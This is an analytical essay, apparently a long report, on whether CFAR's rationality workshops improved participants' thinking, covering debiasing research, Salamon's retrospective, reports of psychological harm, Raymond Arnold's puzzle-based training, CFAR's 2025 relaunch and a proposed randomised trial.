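Keys's survey of CFAR's participants used the first of these designs. If it overstated gains by the same proportion, the true gains would be about a quarter smaller, and the gain in conscientiousness would be 0.18 rather than 0.24. A sceptic might expect a larger correction, though regression to the mean could be a bigger problem for CFAR than for an ordinary course.

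*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially during a normal college education, but that efforts to teach it across the whole curriculum don't necessarily produce further gains in the long run. Many of CFAR's participants had already been to university, so they probably had less left to learn than the schoolchildren included in the average of 0.30.

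The most discouraging results come from attempts to train the mind's basic capacities. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic, is closely related to intelligence, so many researchers hoped that exercising it would make people more intelligent. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have reviewed this work, along with studies of whether learning chess or music makes children better at school subjects. They found that people get better at the tasks they practise and at similar ones, but improve only slightly on very different tasks. These small gains shrink to almost nothing in the better experiments, where the comparison group spends the same time on some other activity and has the same reason to expect an improvement.

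This counts against the hope that a few days of mental exercise will make people better at everything. It counts less against CFAR, which taught methods. A method such as looking for a reference class applies wherever there are similar past cases, and people can use it without improving their memory. But it only helps if they remember to use it, and most failures of transfer in debiasing research seem to happen because people don't. Morewedge and colleagues cite several reviews in which people didn't apply their training to unfamiliar problems because they failed to see that the problems had the same structure.

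Schooling is the main exception to the rule that training doesn't raise intelligence test scores. People who stay in school longer score higher, but that might be because clever children stay on. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that try to separate the effect of schooling from this difference in who stays. Some compared people with different amounts of schooling who had scored the same when they were younger. Others used changes in the law that forced a whole generation to stay on. Across 42 data sets, an extra year of school raised IQ by 1 to 5 points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*.

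Extra schooling raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, an effect size of 0.07 to 0.33, for about a thousand hours of lessons. A CFAR workshop has about fifty hours of classes and conversation. If the benefit were proportional to time, a workshop would raise IQ by 0.05 to 0.25 points, which no test could detect. Schooling may also do more to improve the specific skills used in IQ tests than to improve general intelligence.

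### Rationality and intelligence

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued since the 1990s that IQ tests miss an important part of good thinking. An IQ test presents a clear problem and tells people to solve it. Outside the test, people also have to notice that there is a problem, distrust their first answer and look for evidence against it. Stanovich thinks people of equal intelligence differ a good deal in how often they do these things. They also differ in what they have learned, and even a clever person can't apply rules of probability they have never met. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for thinking badly despite being intelligent enough to think well.

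The puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, which CFAR used in its survey, is one of his examples. Most people say there isn't enough information to answer it, because they don't think to try both possibilities for Anne.

In 2016 Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published *The Rationality Quotient*, which sets out a long test called the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. The test covers topics including probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and anchoring, and knowledge that helps with decisions, such as how interest and investments work. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to do well on this test too, so the two kinds of test are only partly separate.

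Some accounts overstate the separation between intelligence and rationality. *A way to change adult behaviors* (Bownds, 2016) summarises an article by the psychologists Hambrick and Burgoyne as showing that people with high IQs are no less prone to dysrationalia, and that a single session of training can improve rationality but not intelligence. The forecasting tournament counts against the first claim, since cleverer people made better forecasts. In the racing case, however, neither grades nor business school admission test scores predicted who would race, though everyone in that sample had got into the same business school, and ability is a poor predictor among people who are all able. A single session probably can't raise intelligence, but years of schooling do raise IQ scores.

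If Stanovich is right, CFAR's survey, with its one reasoning puzzle and three tests of bias, mostly measured the wrong things. A test like his would have been closer to what the workshops were for. A trial that used one would also have been more affordable than the one with 780 people that a gain of 0.2 requires. Suppose that a workshop improved reasoning by 0.3, as teaching critical thinking does on average. The usual formula then gives

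2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 174

people in each group. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts this to 174 × (1 − 0.7²) = 89. Allowing for the 31 per cent who didn't answer CFAR's second survey, it would need about 130 in each group. That is four or five workshops, and CFAR ran nine in 2014. The other 130 people would have to wait a few months for a place.

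The test in such a trial would have to be harder than the survey's three tests of bias, which left CFAR's participants no room to improve. It would also have to be independent of the workshop, or the instructors would be teaching the answers. One solution is to include kinds of problem that the classes don't cover, as Morewedge and colleagues did with confirmation bias. A short intelligence test before and after the workshop would show whether it had changed how well people used their ability or, much less likely, the ability itself.

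### Open-ended research

In all these experiments, people worked on a question that someone else had formulated. The racing students had the two graphs they needed in front of them, and the forecasters knew exactly what would count as a yes. A researcher often has to find the question first, decide what evidence would answer it, and then produce that evidence. None of the experiments tested whether training helps with that.

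Studies of experts suggest that good judgement in one field often fails to carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues give several examples. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic give inconsistent answers to similar moral dilemmas, just as other academics do. Doctors choose differently between the same treatments depending on whether they are told how many patients survive or how many die. All these experts had years of training, whereas a CFAR workshop lasts four days. More hopefully, courses in statistics do seem to make people more likely to apply statistics to everyday problems.

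Forecasting is the skill from these experiments that Ruth could most plausibly use in her own work. She gave her tool a 65 per cent chance of passing its test on the second model. Someone with the tournament's training would ask how often such attempts succeed. Suppose Ruth finds twelve earlier attempts to move a similar tool from one model to another, of which only three, or 25 per cent, succeeded. She has reasons to think her case is better than most, so she settles on 40 per cent. By the rule she agreed with Daniel, her confidence in carrying on falls from 0.62 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and she now thinks she should probably join his project.

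That would improve how she spends the next six weeks, but the training wouldn't give her a better idea for a tool. It also wouldn't help much with the question behind her project, whether catching false answers would make a very powerful AI any safer. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no similar past cases to count. She also wouldn't find out whether she was right in 102 days, the average life of a question in the tournament.

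## What CFAR's founders, staff and critics concluded

CFAR's teachers had trouble telling whether their classes helped, since the results could take years to show. In 2022 Salamon wrote *Comment reply*, a long LessWrong post on why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped toward what she called a real art of rationality, meaning methods that help people make progress on hard problems in the outside world, such as AI risk. She described the post as guesswork and warned that other staff saw things differently. Still, her account is easier to believe because she had run much of CFAR herself and most of the mistakes she described were her own.

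The post grew out of an exchange with the LessWrong user gjm, who had asked Salamon what problem she thought CFAR shared with every self-help movement since the 1960s. gjm suggested five possible answers, and Salamon took up two and added two of her own.

### Why CFAR got less far

She agreed with gjm that it is hard to tell a helpful technique from a harmful one. She had heard several adults describe how, as children, they decided never to get angry because they didn't want to be like an angry parent. The plan seemed sensible, but it cut them off from their anger without getting rid of it. Such mistakes are hard to undo because they can affect the judgment people need to recognize them. For example, someone who no longer notices their anger may miss a sign that something is wrong.

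Salamon also thought people's motives were mixed, usually without their knowing it. Participants wanted to learn rationality partly to impress others and to belong. Instructors enjoyed the influence that came with techniques people admired. Many people asked CFAR to help them work on their goals for more hours a day, or to convince themselves of things they "already knew". She came to distrust such requests, because boredom, tiredness and doubt often lead people to better goals. Someone who trains herself to be at her desk by nine whatever her mood may get more done, but she may also stop noticing that she dreads the project because it is going nowhere.

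CFAR also did too little to test its classes on outside problems. Staff judged a class by how students responded, whether they themselves found it convincing, and whether they liked how it changed people. They did much less to check whether it had helped anyone make long-term progress on something outside the workshop. Salamon thought such checks tend to be neglected because they are slow, unpredictable and unrewarding. Developers who skip them have more classes to show and get more attention.

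If CFAR writes ten versions of a class and keeps the one students like best, that version will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for popularity. If popularity and usefulness have a correlation of 0.3, it will on average be only 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean for usefulness. If the correlation is zero, CFAR could revise for years and end up with classes that people enjoy far more but that help them no more than the first drafts did.

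Salamon had once expected participants' own goals, such as doing well in graduate school, improving a relationship or speaking better in public, to provide the missing check. She later decided that most such goals were unsuitable, because in many parts of life the quickest way to feel that one is making progress is to persuade other people, or oneself, of something. She wanted goals that depend on predicting or building things in the physical world, such as mathematics, programming or woodwork. In her view, doing science qualifies, but being regarded as a good scientist only partly does.

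AI safety seemed a suitable goal, and Salamon cared about it a great deal, but nobody could tell within a useful time whether a class had made AI safer. CFAR ran about sixty retreats in eight years, so it could revise a class about sixty times based on ratings, but only four times if it had to wait two years for each result. It did get plenty of quick feedback on other things, such as whether people moved into AI safety careers, thought CFAR was impressive, or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believes she responded to this feedback even while telling herself and others that she was only helping people think.

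Her clearest example comes from the workshops for computer scientists. MIRI kept some of its research private, so possible recruits had to judge its researchers by how well the people they met seemed to think. Salamon therefore tried to make the staff look good. She avoided asking basic questions about neural networks and chose classes partly for how competent they would make the staff seem. She often kept her opinions to herself when they might look foolish, or when they went against MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. She thinks this made honest conversation harder, although plenty of ordinary employers do the same. Participants had come to watch people reason, and she was hiding the parts where someone is ignorant or mistaken.

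The other suggestion she took from gjm was that, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "every cause wants to be a cult", and that self-help causes are especially prone to this. If a group agrees that certain people can fix others' psychological problems, and that anything getting in the way of the cause is probably such a problem, then people with power over a colleague's job can put pressure on the details of that colleague's mind. Salamon thinks universities and middle-class culture also restrict what people can think, so she didn't conclude that CFAR should have been more conventional.

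In the comments, Salamon added that CFAR had mostly treated rationality as an individual skill, when a large part of it is resisting pressure from groups. This is surprising, since her 2016 announcement had named collective epistemology as the bottleneck. When another commenter asked whether CFAR had ever held a pre-mortem on itself, she said she wished it had. The staff had considered what would happen if the money ran out or a particular workshop failed, but they had rarely done the same for their long-term goals, even though they taught Murphyjitsu, a pre-mortem technique, to nearly everyone who came.

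### Yudkowsky's three warnings

Yudkowsky had warned about much of this before CFAR existed. In *Something to Protect* (2008), he argued that people become very good at reasoning for the sake of something they care about more than being rational. Salamon had hoped that the survival of humanity would play that role. It gave the staff a powerful motive, but a motive only improves people's methods if they can see which methods work, and that is hard when results take many years to appear.

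In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* (2009), Yudkowsky feared that schools of rationality would multiply as schools of psychotherapy had, with little evidence that any worked better than the others. CFAR never followed its trial of 32 people with a larger one. One commenter on Salamon's post guessed that hardly anyone at CFAR had read Stanovich's work on testing rationality, and he knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to build its own test. His impression was that many people had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard, and turned to something more promising.

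In *Mandatory Secret Identities* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed that teachers of rationality should have another serious occupation, be good enough at it to earn respect, and never be respected more for their teaching than for that other work. CFAR did the opposite between 2012 and 2020, when full-time staff did most of the teaching and curriculum development. When CFAR announced its return in 2025 with only part-time staff, Salamon admitted that Yudkowsky had made this argument to her and that she hadn't believed him.

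Part-time teaching is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because an excellent programmer can still teach a useless class on planning. Her programming job helps if she uses the technique she teaches there, records the results, and drops the class when the technique makes no difference.

### Internal double crux as self-persuasion

Salamon's main example of a technique that went wrong is internal double crux, in which people talk through a conflict between what they have concluded and what they feel. She designed it to help people reason, but admitted that she promoted it partly because it won them over on AI risk. She now thinks it often helped the more verbal part of a person's mind overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was mistaken.

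She described a man she called Bob, who had burnt out badly while working directly on AI safety. After she took him through the exercise, he told her happily that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the same kind of work and burnt out badly about a year later. She has several similar stories about other people and other inner conflicts, and together these cases led her to see the exercise as a means of self-persuasion.

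Some people who return to a job that exhausted them will burn out again with or without an exercise, so Bob's case alone proves little. But his reluctance was evidence about the job, and the exercise removed that reluctance without changing the job. Salamon's other stories are more worrying because they involve different topics, though she chose them from memory and didn't say how often such exercises went well.

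It is easy to see how Salamon missed the problem, since she was already convinced that AI risk was real. Suppose an honest exercise would persuade 60 per cent of doubters if the risk is real and 20 per cent if it isn't, while an exercise in self-persuasion would persuade 60 per cent either way. She would have expected 60 per cent from both, so she couldn't tell which kind she had by seeing people persuaded. She could have found out by trying the exercise on a set of claims, half of them false, when she knew which were false and the participants didn't. An honest exercise would have made their beliefs more accurate, while self-persuasion would have made them more confident of whatever they had hoped was true.

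Her criticism puzzled a former participant because the class had taught him the reverse. He remembered being told to be open to either side being right, to let the less verbal side express itself in its own way, and not to let the verbal side give it a silly name. He rarely needed to look for a crux, because the answer was usually obvious once he had listened to both sides. He wondered whether most people really came away listening less to their feelings, but nobody had data on this. Both accounts may be right, since using the exercise carefully and alone on an ordinary problem is different from doing it with an instructor who hopes for a particular answer.

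By December 2025, Salamon was saying she liked Focusing but not internal double crux. She now thinks people should listen to each of their conflicting parts in turn instead of having the parts argue with each other.

### Replies from staff and alumni

The first person to reply to Salamon's post wrote that CFAR "actually got quite far" and that people would wrongly remember the post as an explanation of CFAR's failure. He praised the quality of some classes and the variety of the European workshops. He especially valued the curriculum's balance, because two biases can cancel each other out.

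Suppose a project takes 100 hours and its results are worth 150 hours of work. A person who undervalues future rewards by half values the results at 75 hours. If she also underestimates the work by half, she expects it to take 50 hours and correctly decides to do it. If she then learns to estimate the work accurately but still undervalues the reward, she compares 75 with 100 and wrongly turns the project down. The commenter worried that groups borrowing from CFAR would adopt only the classes that teach people to override intuition with deliberate reasoning.

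Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some good. People at workshops often became more aware of their choices for at least four days and sometimes for months, and many made friends or found collaborators. She still rated several classes highly, including the inner simulator, goal factoring, double crux, Focusing, and one on trying to solve a problem for five minutes by the clock before calling it impossible. In a later discussion she mentioned that the programmer Edward Kmett had tried the class on Focusing for research and then made a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on for a while. That is one case, but she wished CFAR had collected results like it, because an expert can check whether someone has made progress on a technical problem.

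One alumnus wrote that the workshops had permanently increased his sense of agency, though he would be surprised if this were true of most participants. A reader of CFAR's handbook never went to a workshop because CFAR seemed "far too culty" to him, but he still used the handbook's trigger-action plans and inner simulator. He called it the best self-help manual he had ever read, but said that nothing in it had changed his life. Since CFAR now gives the handbook away, a fair test of the workshops would compare them with reading it.

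Another defence was that CFAR's surroundings were to blame. The same commenter who thought it had got quite far called the San Francisco Bay Area the best place in the world for producing catchy ideas, seeking influence and raising money for persuasion. It might therefore need rationality teachers more than anywhere else but be a bad place to develop the teaching. Salamon thought this had had a big effect. But CFAR's staff were part of those surroundings and helped to shape them, so it is hard to separate the influence of one from that of the other.

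Unreal, a LessWrong user who had worked at CFAR, worried that readers would conclude its problems were easy to fix, or that it just hadn't been very good. She thought it had attempted something extremely ambitious that was likely to fail in some way. As she understood it, CFAR's mission under Michaud was to find and train people who could respond to existential risks. She suggested that few suitable people might exist and that nobody might know how to recognise them. She added that people who had built their self-respect on being clever took it badly when CFAR assessed them. She also suggested that training might take ten years to show results. CFAR held its first workshops in 2012, so its earliest alumni now offer a way to test that idea. Unreal also thought powerful cultural forces had crippled CFAR, partly because of its own cowardice.

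### Whether training can fix the problem

gjm had also suggested that whatever stops people from fulfilling their potential "isn't very fixable by training". Salamon wrote that she would skip the suggestions that seemed wrong or irrelevant to her, and she skipped this one without giving a reason. It would explain CFAR's disappointing results without any mistakes by the staff. gjm offered it as one possibility among several, about self-help in general, and didn't say whether the obstacle was intelligence, temperament or circumstances.

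Another commenter similarly wondered whether it would be better to find people who already think independently and get the right answer than to try to produce them. He had become convinced of AI risk about fifteen years earlier after reading a short story about postage stamps, without knowing anything about Bayesian reasoning. He had also known people who weren't especially clever but grasped such arguments at once.

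These explanations lead to different predictions:

| If the main obstacle was | One would expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too little feedback from outside problems | Courses that check themselves against such problems do much better than CFAR's | Forecasting training did improve accuracy, but only by about two percentage points |
| The Bay Area | The same classes work better elsewhere | Nobody seems to have compared CFAR's American and European workshops |
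| A shortage of suitable people | A few people gain a great deal, and selection matters more than teaching | The superforecasters did far better than trained forecasters, but they also worked harder and in better teams |
| The limits of training itself | Even well-tested courses bring little improvement on unfamiliar problems | Far transfer is usually small, though the racing case is an exception |

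Short training does improve some kinds of judgement, which rules out the strongest version of gjm's idea. A weaker version is that training brings modest gains and rarely turns an ordinary researcher into an excellent one. This fits the experiments at least as well as Salamon's explanation does, and both could be true. With better feedback, CFAR would have learned which of its classes worked, and it might have learned that none worked very well.

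### Reports of psychological harm

Some former insiders were more concerned about harm to people than about wasted effort. In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong. She had been hospitalised in 2017 after a psychotic episode. She described an atmosphere of secrecy about research, fear that AI would soon kill everyone, and intense scrutiny of people's minds and motives. She also reported that at least three other people close to the two organisations had been admitted to psychiatric hospitals. She compared all this with Zoe Curzi's account, published shortly before, of psychological harm at Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation.

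Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had doubted the value of extreme rationality, replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a separate circle of people, which he thought was a more likely cause. Taylor disputed his version. Other commenters argued about how much responsibility lay with the organisations and how much with the social scene around them. Taylor had worked for MIRI, not CFAR, so her experience is better evidence about life in that scene than about how a four-day workshop affects participants.

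Complaints about CFAR's techniques had come from outside as well, including from a small group that protested at its alumni reunion in November 2019.

Counting cases of psychosis can't settle what caused them. According to CFAR, about 1,900 people attended its longer programmes, with some counted more than once. If one young adult in 2,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, about four of the 1,900 would have one over four years even if the workshops were harmless. But among the 200 people closest to MIRI and CFAR, the expected number over three years is only 0.3, and four cases would be far too many to put down to chance. Nobody defined the relevant group before the cases happened, so either figure is open to challenge. Even a real cluster could mean that the scene attracted vulnerable people, that it harmed them, or both.

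CFAR now advises people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It cites some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and its own workshops may trigger such episodes, and it asks all participants not to bring recreational drugs. One reader thought this called for alarm as well as a warning, because psychosis is a loss of the ability to tell what is real, and a good rationality course should make that less likely.

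Salamon wrote that many of CFAR's instructors also had "very hard times" between 2013 and 2020. They travelled constantly and led emotionally intense sessions when they were exhausted, and many worked more than 60 hours a week. They sometimes used their techniques for changing people's minds to get a colleague to push harder for a project they cared about themselves. Salamon now thinks some of this was unhealthy.

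Sabien, who wrote the handbook and worked at CFAR until 2019, went further. When the new workshops were announced, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He accused some staff of not reliably putting participants' interests first and of not always disclosing their aims for them. By his account, this hadn't been a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants, which leaves up to 95 people out of 1,900. He declined to give details, saying he didn't want to needlessly damage the community. Another commenter objected that nobody can answer an accusation without specifics, and that it would hang over CFAR for years.

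Salamon denied that CFAR had ever neglected its duty of care. She said she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. A colleague from the workshops for computer scientists supported her and said he knew of no participant the staff had exploited. But he remembered that it could feel callous to spend days in deeply personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a staff meeting that they weren't good enough. A third person, who had benefited from CFAR, said it had often made people reason worse in groups by giving newcomers too little say in what the group believed.

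Sabien knew CFAR from the inside, but he had also been unhappy with how it treated him, and his accusation is too general to check. Salamon and her colleague were defending their own work. Even the facts they all agree on are troubling, since they include days of intimate conversation that doubled as a job interview. A simple safeguard would have been to keep anyone who heard a participant's troubles from voting on whether to hire them.

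### What CFAR changed

In December 2025, CFAR (2025) published a series of posts on what it had changed its mind about. Salamon wrote that fear about AI had led her to pay most attention to participants who might do good safety work, give money or spread CFAR's ideas. She thought the staff had tried to do something to people and had claimed more authority about how to think than they had earned. CFAR no longer presents itself as a way to reduce AI risk or asks for money on that basis. Salamon has thus given up the case for CFAR that she made in December 2016.

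She also adopted a rule against large sacrifices without feedback. Participants should try a technique only if it makes sense to them. Staff should find that working at CFAR makes their own lives better, or at least no worse, without counting on unseen benefits in the distant future. If CFAR can't keep to this rule, she plans to close it. Most former colleagues and friends she heard from were glad CFAR had returned, but several had doubts.

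The rule should make it harder for anyone to sacrifice their health to a cause on a founder's word. It is less useful for judging whether people think better, because it relies on their own sense of whether they have benefited. Salamon explained in 2022 how a change of mind can distort that sense. Her evidence that the new workshops are healthier has the same weakness. She felt relaxed around the participants in November 2025, and the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys. The most popular activity was a three-and-a-half-hour session in which participants took turns spending ten minutes on anything they liked with a partner's help.

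CFAR lists the lack of outside checks among its unsolved puzzles. Salamon's example of such a check comes from Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, where people experiment with drugs and new identities but also have to repair complicated electronic sculptures without spare parts. However strange their state of mind, they can tell whether a repair worked by whether the sculpture lights up. She has asked readers to suggest a similar check for workshops.

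## Training redesigned around checkable problems

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer who also works on the site's software, was already building training around an outside check while Salamon was still looking for one. He often used techniques he had learned from CFAR, and he thought he had become better at thinking over the previous twelve years, but not obviously better. In 2023 he set out to practise on hard puzzles with known answers until he was demonstrably better at solving them, and to give up fairly soon if it didn't work. If such practice makes people much better at unfamiliar problems, CFAR's weakness was how it taught. If people improve only at the puzzles, better checks would have shown CFAR that its classes weren't working, but wouldn't have fixed them.

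### Forty hours of physics puzzles

In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Arnold (2023) described CFAR as having started with a vague goal, producing formidable and clear-thinking people, and taken a step or two towards something it could measure. He started with something he could measure, using puzzles from *Thinking Physics* that need little formal mathematics. He chose the collection mainly because he could begin at once.

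In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a boat carrying a boulder floats on a pond. If someone pushes the boulder overboard and it sinks, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? It falls, because the boulder pushes aside its own weight in water when it is in the boat. On the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume of water, which weighs less than the boulder.

Arnold's method has four steps:

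1. Work on a puzzle until you are 95 per cent sure of your answer.
2. Check it, and think about how you could have solved the puzzle better.
3. Grade yourself partly on the answer, but mainly on whether you learned something new about how to think.
4. Choose the next puzzle for how much it is likely to teach you.

Someone who got the boat problem wrong might realise that they could have found the answer by considering an extreme case. A pebble as heavy as a car would push aside a car's weight of water while it was in the boat, and almost none once it sank to the bottom. Trying an extreme case might also help with other kinds of problems.

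The 95 per cent rule tests confidence as well as physics. A person who is right 95 per cent of the time has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting four or more puzzles wrong out of 20, so four mistakes are a strong sign of overconfidence. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect, because someone who is right 85 per cent of the time will make four or more mistakes in only about a third of sets of 20.

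Grading yourself on what you learned is less reliable, because a lesson can feel important and never help again. Arnold planned to check over a longer period whether he was solving more puzzles and getting better at his job. Arnold (2024), in *Rationality Research Report*, wrote that it took him 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the puzzles. He spent most of the length of a CFAR workshop on this one kind of problem.

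A reader tried something similar on Snakebird, a puzzle game, and had the clearest result of anyone. In 2019 the reader had finished the main game but not the bonus levels, which still seemed impossible after replaying a few main levels. After replaying thirty of the forty main levels, the reader beat all six bonus levels in about three days. But the reader had played mostly for fun, without always planning ahead as Arnold suggested, so ordinary practice may explain the improvement. The improvement was also in the game the reader had practiced, as earlier research on transfer would predict.

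Arnold predicted that people can learn to think better even in fields where feedback is poor, but he wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the method worked. He added that he would count it as a failure if he hadn't found much better exercises than the physics puzzles within about six months.

### From puzzles to plans

In early 2024 Arnold spent six weeks on the project. He tried out exercises on participants in MATS, a programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors, first in a one-day workshop and then individually with three of them. He experimented with difficult science questions, puzzle games, and finding a bug in a small program without running it. He wanted exercises of about three hours, in fields as different as possible, so that people would have to learn how to approach new problems. Between exercises they would use the same skills on their own work.

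CFAR had taught many techniques in a few days, hoping each person would find one to three that helped. Arnold wanted to teach a few closely related skills over one or two weeks, then hold weekly practice sessions for six to twelve months. He thought it had been reasonable for CFAR to try teaching rationality for its own sake in the hope that this would also reduce existential risk, but his impression was that it hadn't worked very well. Instructors who help people discover their goals while hoping those goals will involve AI may make it harder for people to answer honestly. Arnold told readers that he was teaching people to solve confusing problems because he wanted better research on existential risk.

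By spring he had settled on planning as the main skill, and he ran a four-day workshop. *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (Arnold, 2024) says that participants spent the first day on puzzles, predicting how each exercise would go. They spent the second day on their long-term plans, writing up at least two that seemed worth pursuing. On the third day they did exercises of their choice and worked on their second-favourite plan, to make it feel like a real option. On the last day they planned the following week. Ruth, the researcher with the stalled tool, would have had to work out Daniel's project in as much detail as her own, and write down what she would see if hers were failing.

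Nine people came and two dropped out. Eight rated the workshop against what they would otherwise have been doing, on a scale where 4 meant about the same and 7 was the highest score. The average was 5.5, and two people gave it a 4. Six people said how much they would have paid at most, and their answers averaged about $800. Arnold had hoped for better plans, but he thought nobody had made a major change to a long-term plan, and he wasn't sure one workshop could bring that about. One person realised that they badly needed a holiday. Many seemed to have changed how they planned, but he couldn't yet tell whether the change would last or help.

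People's willingness to pay is a weak test of whether the workshops were changing anything, though Arnold regarded it as a useful one. CFAR charged $3,900 for eight years and still couldn't tell which of its classes helped. Arnold's workshop produced better evidence, four days of predictions and puzzle answers. Arnold published participants' ratings and what they would have paid, but no comparison of their accuracy on the first and last days. That comparison would have measured their thinking, though only roughly, because there were nine people and the exercises differed each day.

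That October he ran another version, cut from four days to two and a half to fit a weekend. One participant, a research lead at the AI safety organisation Timaeus who already practised in a similar way and enjoyed Arnold's posts, wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*. Such people can help improve a course, but they might have improved without it, and their results don't show how well it would work for a typical researcher.

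### Doubts about transfer

Several readers doubted that puzzles resemble alignment research at all. One argued that alignment is an early-stage science, where the hard part is finding the right question. Charles Darwin boarded the *Beagle* believing, like almost every naturalist of his time, that species never changed. He tested predictions about rock formations during the voyage, but he couldn't have used a quick check to test an assumption he had never thought to question. The reader feared that researchers who rely on quick checks would force a confusing problem into a neat form before they understood it.

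Arnold replied that researchers already do this by drifting towards quick machine learning experiments and away from the harder problems. He wanted to give them something better than following their curiosity for years and hoping they had good taste. Another critic thought that practice on solved problems mostly helps with other solved problems. But he admitted that the physicist Michael Faraday was an awkward case for this view, since Faraday worked with quick checks and was also excellent at finding new questions.

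A more basic objection was that general methods contain too little. One reader guessed that knowledge of the particular field is about 95 per cent of what it takes to break a skill into smaller skills well. He also thought that many great discoverers had been lucky, or badly wrong about other things. Arnold accepted much of this as a description of how science normally works, and wondered whether training could improve the best researchers or only the worst. A more pessimistic colleague of his believed that people either have the deep habits of mind that alignment needs or don't, and that teaching barely helps. This is close to gjm's suggestion that training can't fix what holds people back.

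Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander argue that experiments on transfer underestimate people's ability to apply what they learn to new problems, because participants never get to know the first problem well. Economists who know supply and demand thoroughly, for example, recognize it in many situations. If Hofstadter and Sander are right, forty hours of practice should transfer better than forty-five minutes, and an experiment could compare the two.

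Arnold also considered ways to help researchers without teaching them much, such as weekly coaching or a full-time assistant who notices when they are distracted or stuck. He knew of one senior researcher who had hired an assistant and felt two to four times as productive. That is one person's impression, but if such help works, it might be a better use of money than a workshop, even if training works too.

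### CFAR's return

CFAR announced four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, after a break of nearly three years. Its next step was a short workshop with several instructors. Davis Kingsley's *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (2025) describes how it grew out of his plan to teach a few classes at a summer camp. CFAR held its first full workshop since 2022 in November 2025 and a second in Texas in January 2026.

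About two-thirds of the material is the old curriculum, including trigger-action plans and the inner simulator. CFAR drew the rest from sources such as Friedrich Hayek's economics and Christopher Alexander's writing on design. Participants learn, for example, to log the times their reactions surprise them. Other themes are pride in craftsmanship and where people get the energy for hard or uncertain work. CFAR calls the new material "honoring who-ness", meaning that it respects how a person already works instead of imposing techniques from outside.

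CFAR once looked for people who might do good work on AI safety, but it now invites anyone who would enjoy spending four days with other enthusiasts. It described its workshop of 30 September to 4 October 2026 as "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists". A convention can succeed without making anyone a better researcher, so its success would be little evidence for or against Salamon's 2016 premises.

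Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year in its early days, recalled wanting participants to become more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty, better at judging when a long shot is worth trying, and able to consider conflicting desires with curiosity. Salamon rated how well this described the new workshops at about "5 out of 10". Leah also recalled CFAR teaching with betting games, which it could use to measure judgement about long shots.

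CFAR seems to have published no such measurements by early October 2026. In its 2025 announcement, it asked readers what data it should collect. It also told donors that most of its material had never been through a randomised trial and that it wasn't trying to be as data-driven as possible. Its website still displays reviews from workshops before 2020 and an average rating of 9.2 out of 10. Salamon wrote that the old curriculum was "fairly cool, but didn't feedback its way to superpowers".

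Money may limit what CFAR can find out. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, and it has stopped appealing to them on that basis. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, or four months' expenses. CFAR gave donors these estimates for 2026:

| Item | Expected net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Its venue in Bodega Bay, after $200,000 from renting it out | $85,000 |
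| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Developing the curriculum | $25,000 |

These come to about $313,000, which is why CFAR wanted roughly $200,000 in new donations. It expected to save some of the venue's cost by holding its own events there. The November workshop lost about $28,400, although a workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit. CFAR also seems to have run fewer workshops than it planned. When it announced the autumn workshop, it mentioned only the two it had held in November and January.

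### A test that would settle it

Arnold sketched a first experiment in 2023. A large group would spend a few months on problems from several very different fields, with each problem taking from a couple of hours to a couple of days. Each person would get the problems in a random order, so that differences in difficulty cancel out, and would record predictions about whether their current approach would work. If training helps, people who get a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who get it early. But people might also improve just from getting used to long puzzles, so Arnold wanted a control group. The most useful one would work on the same problems without any lessons.

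He also wanted other people to write test questions in fields he knew nothing about, so that he couldn't teach to the test even by accident, and to allow for differences in IQ. This experiment could show whether the training transfers to new kinds of puzzle. It couldn't show whether it transfers to alignment, which needs a slower trial with working researchers:

1. Recruit people who already do alignment research, and have each write a proposal for their next project.
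2. Assign them at random to a training workshop or to a retreat of the same length, with the same mix of people, where they work on their own projects.
3. Give both groups the same amount of follow-up, with practice sessions for one and ordinary conversation about work for the other.
4. A year later, collect each person's best piece of work and a new proposal.
5. Remove the names and have several experts score everything without knowing who had the training.

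All the participants already work in the field, so recruitment can't explain a difference between the groups. The second retreat controls for the benefits of rest and good company. The results must also include people who leave early, as two of Arnold's nine participants did.

Scoring would be the hardest part because, as Arnold pointed out, the most respected alignment researchers disagree about which problems are hard and what counts as progress. The judges should therefore come from rival schools of thought, and the organisers should report each school's scores separately. If only the judges who share the instructors' opinions prefer the trained group's work, the workshop has probably taught those opinions instead of better thinking.

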